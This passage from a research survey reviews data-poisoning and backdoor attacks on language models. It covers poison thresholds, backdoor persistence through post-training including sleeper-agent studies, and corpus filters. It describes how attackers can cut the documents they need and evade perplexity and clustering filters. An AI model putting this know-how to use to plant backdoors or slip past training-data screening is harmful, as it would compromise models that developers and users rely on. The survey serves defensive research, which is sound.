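Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that adding clean data does not protect a model from a fixed number of poisoned examples. Their data show clearly that a high share of poisoned examples is not enough for an attack to work. The evidence that a low share would be enough is weaker, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and every run with less than 15% poison had fewer than 600 poisoned examples, which put it below the threshold. Runs with more clean data also trained for more steps, which might have offset some of the dilution. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether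 1,000 poisoned examples would still work among 100,000 clean ones.

Thresholds also vary with model size. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned a classifier that detects malicious instructions so that it labeled them harmless when a trigger was present. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the attack had almost no effect at 10 poisoned examples and succeeded completely at 25. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 58% success at 5 examples and nearly complete success at 15. This suggests that larger models can need fewer poisoned examples, but because Lelle kept the clean data fixed, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data.

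| Experiment | Model | Behaviour | Clean data | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Between 100 and 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | Obeying harmful requests | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | About 30 to 34, by formula |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switching to German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 |
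| Lelle | 1.5 billion parameters | Misclassification | 546 examples | About 15 to 25 |
| Lelle | 7 billion parameters | Misclassification | 546 examples | About 5 to 15 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | 4 billion parameters | Leaking credentials | 795 to 3,181 examples | About 750 to 1,000 |

The experiments define success differently, so the last column is only a rough comparison, but the thresholds differ by a factor of more than 50. Developers therefore can't treat 250 documents as a safe limit, and that number may not be enough for every attacker's purpose.

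### When clean data changes the result

A backdoor is harder to keep hidden when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones. In Pallakonda and colleagues' runs, 31 of the 36 backdoors installed with no more poisoned than clean examples stayed inactive on at least 98% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. The others often leaked credentials without the trigger, which would make them easy to notice. This problem might affect a supplier who writes most of a small fine-tuning set, but not an attacker on the open web, because planted text is always a tiny part of a web corpus.

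Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) built on the finding that a model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. They told one model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing a certain name. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists of numbers to the training data, with other names or no name in the prompts, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the original name and to none of the others. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone had no effect.

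Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name always appears together with the number task, so nothing links German to the name in particular. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the trait. The effect also occurs without hidden signals. In a small image classifier, 500 mislabelled digits with a marker caused errors on 9.8% of marked test images of other digits. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the marker, the error rate rose to 60.5%.

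This complicates the idea of dilution, because a developer could test a suspicious data set on its own, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by mixing in clean data. But the clean data has to resemble the poison. The German backdoor disappeared when the researchers replaced the ordinary number lists with general instructions and answers.

Adding enough clean data weakened the backdoor, at least when there was barely enough poison. With 500 poisoned lists, the model's highest rates of answering in German were 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 clean lists, and 0% and 2% with 200,000. The decline began when a batch contained, on average, fewer than one poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the highest rates stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists.

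Souly and colleagues' results show that some backdoors need far less than one poisoned example per batch, so small amounts of poison can affect even large-scale pretraining. Assuming batches of 4 million tokens, only about one in 260 of their 13-billion-parameter model's batches would have contained a poisoned document, yet the model still learned to produce gibberish. A crude pattern probably survives long gaps between poisoned examples better than a faint statistical signal does.

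Some attacks do seem to depend on the share of the data that is poisoned. Clarke and colleagues cite a study of preference training in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a backdoor that worked regardless of the request. The share also mattered in Phantom Transfer, an attack through model-written data. The number of poisoned examples is the better measure for simple backdoors in randomly mixed data, but not for every form of poisoning.

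### Larger models, other designs and harmful behaviours

The largest model in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger and are trained on larger corpora. Even Olmo 3's corpus, at 5.9 trillion tokens, is about 23 times the size of the largest in the study. Developers also often train on much more than 20 tokens per parameter, and the experiments used at most 40.

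Fine-tuning experiments have covered larger models, but the results are uneven. *ToxScreen* (2026) describes attempts to install several backdoors in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. One that caused misclassification worked well at most sizes, including 70 billion, but succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. Yet that model was among the easiest to make violate its safety training. A backdoor that slanted the tone of answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters and failed at 7 and 70 billion. Success did not follow a steady trend with size, which is a reason to be cautious about any general rule based on a few model families.

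Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) reports an attack success rate of about 90% against one such model and concludes that the design is particularly sensitive to poison. But the poison made up 30% or 50% of the data, so the experiment doesn't show what a few hundred poisoned documents would do.

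The evidence on harmful behaviours is also mixed. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples made Llama 3.1 8B obey harmful requests, but planting such behaviour in pretraining appears to be harder. When Hu and colleagues tried to make an agent run an attacker's command, 250 poisoned documents produced no successes after post-training in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They ran each setting only once, and their results don't show whether the models never learned the backdoor or post-training removed it.

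### Whether access or the count limits an attacker

Anthropic, which took part in Souly and colleagues' study, argued that publishing the result would help defenders more than attackers. It said that attackers' main difficulty is getting any of their text into a training set, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page "could always simply make the webpage bigger".

For an attacker who posts comments, the number of poisoned documents needed matters as much as the probability that a page is included in the training data. If an attack needs 1,000 documents instead of 250, the attacker has to comment on about 770,000 random pages instead of 190,000, the same increase as if the inclusion probability had fallen to a quarter of its value. A commenter also can't make someone else's page much bigger.

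Anthropic's argument applies better to someone who owns a website. The owner can easily write another thousand pages, but the filters of three public corpora let through between 0.1% and 50.8% of one site's deliberately false pages. The highest of these rates is about 500 times the lowest, while the thresholds in the table differ by a factor of roughly 50.

Enlarging a single page may work less well than Anthropic suggests. The page would need 420,000 tokens, about the length of several novels, to match the 250 documents. Training software cuts long documents into pieces, and the experiments on spacing suggest that each piece would have less effect if many landed in the same batch. Filters would also accept or reject the page as a whole. Souly and colleagues did not test a single long page, or whether fewer but longer documents could replace 250 of ordinary length.

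The argument also depends on the result it is used to play down, since access can be the main obstacle only because an attack needs few poisoned documents. If an attack needed a fixed share of a large corpus, guaranteed access to one page would be of little use.

Developers may further reduce the number of poisoned pages an attacker needs by repeating good pages in the training data. Clarke and colleagues found that 50,000 poisoned examples seen once and 5,000 seen ten times had similar effects when the total amount of training was the same. If this also holds in pretraining, 36 planted pages in a corpus that repeats its best pages seven times, as Olmo 3's does, could have about the same effect as 250 pages seen once. A developer could avoid this by repeating only pages that outsiders cannot add text to.

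## Training experiments on whether clean post-training removes poison

The 250-document backdoor worked in models tested straight after pretraining, but it might not survive the post-training that developers usually do before release. Anthropic lists surviving post-training among the obstacles an attacker still faces. If post-training removed poison reliably, and removed as much from large models as from small ones, developers would have a defence that would still work as models grow.

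### Early experiments on persistence

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned every model on helpful and harmless conversations and applied preference training on the same data sets. They tested four attacks separately and called an attack persistent if the finished model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

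Three of the four attacks persisted. One made models produce gibberish after a trigger, in up to 100% of tests. Another made them repeat the private instructions in their prompt. A third, which used no trigger, made them favour one product over another or repeat a false fact. The fourth was meant to make models obey harmful requests after a trigger, but it did not consistently increase unsafe answers. The trigger still changed those models' output, often making it incoherent, and the researchers suspect that the models were too weak to learn the intended behaviour.

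Another likely reason is that the post-training data included many safe answers to harmful requests, which directly countered the fourth attack, but nothing that countered producing gibberish. After post-training, the gibberish attack was also about as effective at a poisoning rate of 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%, or a million tokens. Larger models leaked their instructions more readily, but the other attacks showed no clear trend with size.

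*Sleeper Agents*, published earlier in 2024, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to contain a backdoor, such as one that inserted security flaws into code, and then gave it standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed them best, especially from smaller models. Zhang and colleagues object that Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data. An outsider who posts on the web cannot do that, although the supplier of a finished model could.

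*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicated the sleeper agent experiments with open Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) used to insert it, and on whether the poisoned examples came from a model that reasoned in writing. Under similar recipes, training on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from the larger model but not from the smaller one, the reverse of the earlier trend. Training the models to talk like pirates, which is unrelated to the backdoor, removed it in most cases. The replicators predict that this would also have removed the original backdoors, though they used different models and possibly a different optimiser.

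In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer unknowingly builds a programming agent on a tampered model. The backdoored models initially leaked credentials in 100% of triggered tests. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean records of agents solving programming tasks reduced the rate to 8% in a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% at 7 billion and 7% at 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks barely changed the rates, which were then 7%, 20% and 8% respectively.

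These figures show no steady trend with size, and the largest model is a doubtful case. Its score on a standard set of programming tasks fell from 33.7% to 6.7% after Zhan and colleagues installed the backdoor, so it no longer performed like a normal model of its size. The reinforcement learning result agrees with *Sleeper Agents*, where the code backdoor also stayed active through that stage. Reinforcement learning changes behaviour that earns or loses reward, and backdoor behaviour does neither if its trigger never appears in the training tasks.

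### Unrelated and corrective examples

Souly and colleagues tested two ways of removing a backdoor. They continued training some poisoned models on ordinary clean data and trained others on examples that contradicted the unwanted behaviour.

The first test used the Pythia model they had poisoned to switch from English to German. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued pretraining on at least 1,700 clean batches, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had spaced the poison. One version of the backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches. In a separate run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean text as the last.

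Clean training also made the backdoor harder to notice. Right after heavy poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. A little clean pretraining stopped most of these unintended switches, but the real trigger still worked.

Fine-tuning on unrelated data was more effective. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions and answers. After 100,000 of these clean examples, the attack's success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

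Corrective examples worked with far less data. For the German backdoor, these were German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 its success rate was below 30% but did not reach zero. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought the success rate close to zero, whether or not the model had first trained on 52,000 general instructions.

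The developer in this experiment needed to know which behaviour to correct, but not what triggered it. Safety training already includes corrective examples for harmful requests, because every developer expects those. It is much less likely to include examples that correct a switch into German or a bias towards one printer manufacturer. Souly and colleagues also caution that they did not test realistic post-training, and that the backdoor may have been easier to remove because fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo had probably stored it in relatively few parameters.

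Two other studies found that clean training can remove simple backdoors from small models. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, and clean preference training deactivated it in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean fine-tuning reduced a simple backdoor's success rate to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and to below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter model. Both attacks took place during fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about poison present throughout pretraining.

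### A backdoor that grew stronger with model size

Hu and colleagues ran the most complete test so far of poison added only during pretraining. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same corpus of 100 billion tokens and turned each into a command-line agent. The backdoor made the agent run an unwanted command.

Their post-training used only clean data and followed the outline of the Olmo 3 recipe. It began with fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, roughly half about command-line work and the rest general instructions and safe answers. Preference training on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers came next, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

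The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that can occur in a user's own request, and the other was a rare string that an attacker must place where the agent will read it. They gave each model about 1,000 test requests per trigger, ran each request 32 times, and counted the attack as successful on that request if the unwanted command appeared at least once. They reason that a deployed agent will encounter a trigger many times and that an attacker needs only one success.

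The table gives the results for a poison rate of 0.1% after all three stages of post-training. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Parameters | Ordinary text, 32 attempts | Ordinary text, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
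| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

For the ordinary-text trigger, the weakest 4-billion-parameter run was above the strongest run at either smaller size. For the rare-string trigger, runs at different sizes overlap, so that trend is less certain.

Post-training did little to weaken the backdoor. With ordinary text as the trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, the rate averaged 30.2% and ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three runs. Fine-tuning raised the success rate because a model fresh from pretraining has not yet learned the conversation format in which an agent receives requests.

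The attack did not show up on ordinary benchmarks. Poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of general tests, and unpoisoned ones averaged 58.3%. The finished models also did about equally well on command-line tasks. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the unwanted command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and the unpoisoned agents never did.

These results are for the more effective of two sets of poisoned documents. With the other set, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 3.2% over 32 attempts with the ordinary-text trigger and 0.0% with the rare string. It is hard to give post-training a single success rate as a defence, because the same post-training removed or suppressed one version of the attack almost entirely and left another nearly intact.

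### A planted preference that faded with model size

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, plus a small amount of planted text favouring one company over a rival. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples from the Olmo 3 project, without preference training or reinforcement learning.

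To measure the bias, they compared the probabilities a model gave to two answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped. An unpoisoned model preferred the attacker's company a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points a poisoning rate of 0.1% added to that preference, averaged over three pairs of companies.

| Parameters | Added bias after pretraining | Added bias after fine-tuning | Share remaining |
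|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

All sizes learned the preference about equally well, but the larger models lost more of it. They also lost more at a poison rate of 0.01%, where 58% of the preference remained in the smallest model and 18% in the largest.

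The training corpora in this experiment grew with the models, at about 40 tokens per parameter. At a fixed poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model was trained on about 2.6 million poisoned tokens and the largest on about 52 million, 20 times as many. The larger models forgot more even though they were trained on more poison.

The remaining biases are too small to measure precisely. In the 709-million-parameter model, fine-tuning left 2.7 points of bias at a poison rate of 0.01% but only 0.9 points at 0.1%, although more poison would be expected to leave more bias. The results are stronger evidence that the remaining bias declines from the smallest model to the largest than they are for any particular figure for the largest.

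### Why the two trends differ

Hu and colleagues gave the attacker 32 attempts, whereas Graf and colleagues compared two prepared answers once. This difference affects the size of the numbers but does not explain the opposite trends. With one attempt at the ordinary-text trigger, success still rises from 0.7% to 50.9% across Hu and colleagues' models, a proportionally steeper increase than with 32 attempts.

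What the two studies measured matters more. The effect that remains in a finished model is the product of two quantities:

final effect = effect learned in pretraining × share that survives post-training

Graf and colleagues measured both the initial bias and the share that survived. For their largest model, 19.0 points × 0.14 gives a final bias of about 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues could reliably measure only the final effect, because their models could not show the backdoor properly until fine-tuning had taught them the conversation format. Their larger models may have retained more of the backdoor, or they may have learned it better initially. If they learned it much better, the backdoor's final success could rise with model size even while the surviving share fell, and the two studies would not contradict each other.

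The type of behaviour could also explain part of the difference. Fine-tuning on conversations changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including questions about companies. Those conversations don't activate a backdoor, so clean training is less likely to change it. But Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, after preference training as well as fine-tuning. Preferences therefore don't always fade, and the different post-training data or the larger amount of poison in their smaller models may have mattered.

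The distinction between corrective and unrelated data explains less of this disagreement than it might seem to. Hu and colleagues' clean data taught agents to use a command line and avoid harmful answers, but did not specifically teach them to reject the unwanted command. Graf and colleagues' general chat and safety examples were also not designed to correct opinions about the three pairs of companies. The distinction better explains why a few dozen examples weakened Souly and colleagues' German backdoor, while 144,000 failed to remove the one in Hu and colleagues' agents.

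The studies also cover different model sizes, overlapping only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. The largest model in either study is less than a third the size of the largest in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, so extending either trend to frontier models would be a guess. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but say that confirming this would take more computation than they had.

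### How much poison survival requires

A poison rate of 0.1% is hard for an attacker to reach. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, it requires 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues needed about 500,000 documents to reach that rate. At the 0.13% inclusion probability for planted comments, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million random pages to get that many documents into a training set.

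Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts, mostly with the rare-string trigger and with only one training run for each. In the 4-billion-parameter model, success over 32 attempts fell from 20.0% at a rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. At 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%, a slight rise that the researchers attribute to chance. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained a similar amount of text, but here the backdoor appeared in only about 0.07% of individual attempts. With 250 documents, the backdoor never appeared in a finished model.

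An attacker who posts comments would have to try about 1.9 million random pages to place 2,500 documents, roughly twice what Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. A success rate of one in 1,400 may still be dangerous in an agent that millions of people use, particularly if the attacker can show the agent the trigger repeatedly.

The trend with model size is also less clear in the runs with smaller amounts. In some of these runs, Hu and colleagues gave each model a corpus in proportion to its size, as developers usually do, but kept the number of poisoned documents at 50,000. The success rate with the rare string was 0.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 billion, and 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion.

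The middle result is higher than those of all three runs at that size with ten times as many poisoned documents, so chance differences between runs must be large. The steady rise with size comes from experiments that kept the corpus fixed while the model grew. When both grew together, a fixed number of poisoned documents produced no clear trend. Developers face something closer to this second case, and the evidence for it is three single runs.

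Nobody has reported whether the 250-document gibberish backdoor would survive full post-training in the larger models that learned it. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish attack clearly persisted with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which is between those two amounts.

### An experiment that could settle the question

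A decisive experiment would plant a backdoor and a general preference in models of several sizes, from below 1 billion parameters to at least 13 billion, and train each on a corpus proportional to its size. It would repeat this with 250, 2,500 and 50,000 poisoned documents, using the same number for every model size in a series. Each model would then go through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, once with unrelated clean data and once with corrective examples added.

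The researchers would need to measure both behaviours in the same format before and after post-training. For the backdoor, they could train a copy of each pretrained model just enough to follow the conversation format, then use the backdoor's success rate in that copy as the baseline. This would separate how well a model learned the backdoor from how much of it survived post-training. They would also need several runs at each setting, because Hu and colleagues' results varied widely.

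The experiment should also include midtraining, which Hu and colleagues left out and whose effect on poison they say is unknown. Olmo 3's midtraining uses 100 billion tokens, nearly 30 times the amount of clean text that slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' German backdoor. Midtraining might remove far more poison than fine-tuning does, if attackers cannot also poison the midtraining data.

Cost is an obstacle to these experiments, but a large developer could afford them. Pretraining one of Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models took 4.5 days on 16 graphics processors. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens would need about eight times as much computation. To test frontier models, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones still work at the end of training.

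## Tests of screening web text and model-written data

Clean post-training removes some planted behaviours but leaves others almost intact, so developers have good reason to catch poison before training starts. Their existing filters remove poison only by accident, as Graf and colleagues found with planted comments, so researchers have built filters designed to detect it.

### Filters that score how unusual a text is

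The simplest filters use perplexity, the measure that Souly and colleagues used to recognise gibberish. A developer runs an existing language model over every document and discards those whose text the model predicts least well. The threshold is usually a compromise, such as the level at which the filter wrongly discards 5% of clean documents. This works against triggers made of random characters, but less well against fluent poison.

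*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested a perplexity filter on three poisoned data sets. With false alarms limited to 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples among multiple-choice exam questions and none among labelled tweets or open-ended questions. The poisoned examples were less surprising than the clean ones, with a median perplexity of 59 for poisoned tweets and 233 for clean tweets. The trigger for the tweets was their subject, so the text was ordinary. The poison was the wrong label attached to the text, which the filter did not score.

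A loss filter does take the label or answer into account. The developer trains a model on the suspect data and discards the examples it fits worst, since poison is expected to contradict the rest of the set. Wu and colleagues scored the filter by the chance that it rates a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The filter scored 0.029 on the exam questions and 0.000 on the other two sets. It almost always rated the clean example as more suspicious, because the model had learned the consistent poisoned pattern more easily than the varied clean data.

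Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction might help. This would have worked on these three sets, but a web corpus contains a lot of legitimate text that models predict easily, such as licence notices and famous quotations. A developer would also have to know in advance which direction to filter in.

Another version looks for sudden jumps in perplexity within a document, which can occur where someone has inserted a foreign passage into ordinary text. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that this method caught 87.2% of passages inserted at random places, but also flagged 13.6% of clean examples. When they chose the places more carefully and smoothed the surrounding wording, it caught 29.2%.

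### Filters that search a model's internal representations

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, called representations, before producing an output. Two inputs that look alike to a reader can have quite different representations, and several filters use this difference.

The best known is the method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The developer trains a classifier on the suspect data, collects the representations of all examples with the same label, and subtracts their average. The next step is to find v, the direction in which the remaining numbers vary most. Each example then gets a score:

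score = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(x) is the example's representation and R̄ is the average for its label. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again. The method works because a trigger is enough to predict the attacker's label, so training amplifies whatever the network uses to recognise the trigger. This separates the poisoned examples' representations from the rest, even if the examples looked normal in the raw data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the same procedure for models that read program code. Attacks on those models succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

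Activation clustering uses the same representations to divide the examples under each label into two groups, and treats an unusually small or distinct group as suspect.

Neither method transfers easily to pretraining. Both need labels, which web text doesn't have, and a model that has already learned from the poisoned data. Training a full-size model just to clean the data would roughly double the cost, although a smaller model might be enough if it learned the same backdoor.

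The signal also gets weaker as poison becomes rarer. If a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned and lies at a distance Δ from the rest in some direction, the poisoned examples add about ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in that direction. To add as much variance as the clean examples have, they must lie about 1/√ε standard deviations away. That is 10 standard deviations when 1% of the data set is poisoned, and 2,000 when 250 documents in a billion are. The direction of greatest variation in a large corpus will therefore almost certainly reflect some natural difference, such as language or subject.

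Experiments on small image sets suggest the same. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied how unevenly a set of handwritten digits was divided among its ten classes. When the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, activation clustering found 61.8% of the poisoned images. When it was 200 times the size, the method found 0.1%. Detection rates for two other methods fell from 88.1% and 98.9% to almost zero. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the largest class dominating the statistics these filters rely on. This is only indirect evidence about pretraining, because uneven classes differ from a growing corpus.

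### Attacks adapted to the filter

Most attacks in the early literature ignored defences, and simple filters stopped them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, asked what would happen if the attacker planned for the filter. They tested five, which removed examples that were

- far from the average of their class,
- far from that average along the line joining the two classes,
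- badly fitted by a model trained on all the data,
- outside the main pattern of variation in the data, or
- far from their nearest neighbours.

None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters, but their own attacks did, using two ideas. First, they placed poisoned examples close together, so that the examples were one another's neighbours and none looked isolated. Second, for filters that a small cluster cannot fool, they treated the filter's rule as a constraint and searched for the most damaging examples that satisfied it. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

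In these experiments, the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and the classifiers were simple linear ones. The particular numbers have held up less well than the general point that a filter's success against attacks not designed to evade it is weak evidence that it will stop attacks that are.

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to escape this contest by measuring the repetition that attacks depend on. To change a model, a small set of poisoned examples must push it repeatedly in the same direction, which should leave traces across the corpus. In a collection of captioned images, for example, the same phrase may accompany pictures that have little in common. Their filter combines six measurements of such traces and automatically sets how much to remove. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples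 and 5.4% of clean ones, and in 13 of them the attack then worked at most 1% of the time. But it failed against some attacks adapted to it, and it also discarded examples from corpora that contained no poison.

### What a filter achieves when poison is rare

If a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents will remove 225 and leave 25. If the filter also wrongly discards 1% of clean documents, it will remove about 10 million of them.

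This is acceptable for prevention. The developer loses 1% of the corpus, much less than ordinary quality filters remove, and 25 poisoned documents are well below the smallest number that worked in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

The same filter is useless for identifying the attacker. Only one discarded document in about 44,000 is poisoned, so reviewers have little chance of finding it. The developer therefore can't learn who planted the poison or where else that person has published. The developer can't even tell whether there was an attack, because the filter would discard almost the same number of documents from a corpus without any poison.

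The attacker, meanwhile, can restore the original 250 by planting more. If a filter catches a share r of poisoned documents, then

documents the attacker must get past the other filters = 250 / (1 − r)

With r at 0.9, that is 2,500, which is a bigger obstacle for someone posting comments than for someone who owns a website.

This formula does not include corpus size, so if r stays fixed, the filter multiplies the attacker's work by the same factor for any corpus. A second filter multiplies the work again, but only if it catches poison that the first one missed. For example, a second fluency filter would add little to the first. For filters that depend on the poisoned share of the data, r probably falls as the corpus grows, which makes the attacker's task easier.

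The table takes catch rates measured by Li, Xiao and colleagues, by Liang and colleagues, and by Wu and colleagues, and applies them to the same billion documents. Those rates come from much smaller sets with far more poison in them, so the real figures for web text could well be worse.

| Filter and poison | Poison caught | Clean data lost | Poisoned documents left of 250 | Number to plant for 250 to remain |
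|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 1% | 25 | 2,500 |
| Traces of repetition, captioned images | 98.4% | 5.4% | 4 | 15,600 |
| Jumps in perplexity, crude insertions | 87.2% | 13.6% | 32 | 1,950 |
| Jumps in perplexity, smoothed insertions | 29.2% | 13.6% | 177 | 353 |
| High perplexity, exam questions | 2.8% | up to 5% | 243 | 257 |

In the last row, the developer gives up as many as 50 million clean documents to make the attacker plant seven more.

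### Screening a whole corpus for a known subject

A developer can use a language model as a judge, giving it each document with instructions on what to look for. Processing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so a judge as large as the model under training would add about a third to the computation. Developers can reduce this by first using tests that need less computation.

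In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) screened an entire pretraining corpus to produce a model that knew nothing about certain areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon. A language model first extracted key terms from about 24,500 papers on those subjects. A simple text search then checked every document in the corpus, and 91.6% of them contained too few of the terms to need further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, checked the rest. It used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole process took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

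Filtering by key terms alone removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. For the smaller set of data used late in training, adding the classifier reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did no better than chance at judging answers about the removed subjects one at a time, and they did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They also withstood deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times as much as models protected only by post-training could withstand.

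Later work suggests that this kind of filtering becomes more effective as models get larger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them (token filtering). Both methods had more effect on larger models. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could have matched the document-filtered model's level in medicine with a thirtieth of the computation, and the token-filtered model's with about one seven-thousandth.

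Token filtering would suit planted comments, because it can remove one passage and keep the article above it. However, the developer has to specify what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues could list the terms that mark dangerous biology, but a developer facing an unknown attacker has no such list for poison. Hu and colleagues wrote their poison as plain statements of fact, which they say makes it harder to filter, and its subject would not have stood out before the attack.

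Filtering out knowledge of a scientific field also leaves more room for mistakes than filtering out poison. That knowledge comes from many documents, so a model can remain ignorant even if the filter misses a few, but a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough for an attacker. Rathi and Radford note a related worry that models which learn efficiently could pick up a capability from a handful of mislabelled examples.

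O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies such as rudeness, since earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had mixed results. Screening the whole corpus seems most useful against poisoned text about subjects a developer can name in advance, such as false claims about a particular medicine or election.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

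Judges and paraphrasing both depend on the meaning of a text. Research that began in 2025 raised the possibility that a model's writing can carry traits that the meaning of the text doesn't reveal.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a "teacher" model to love cats and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the properly formatted numbers and trained a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the cat, an effect Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. The effect almost disappeared unless teacher and student started from the same model.

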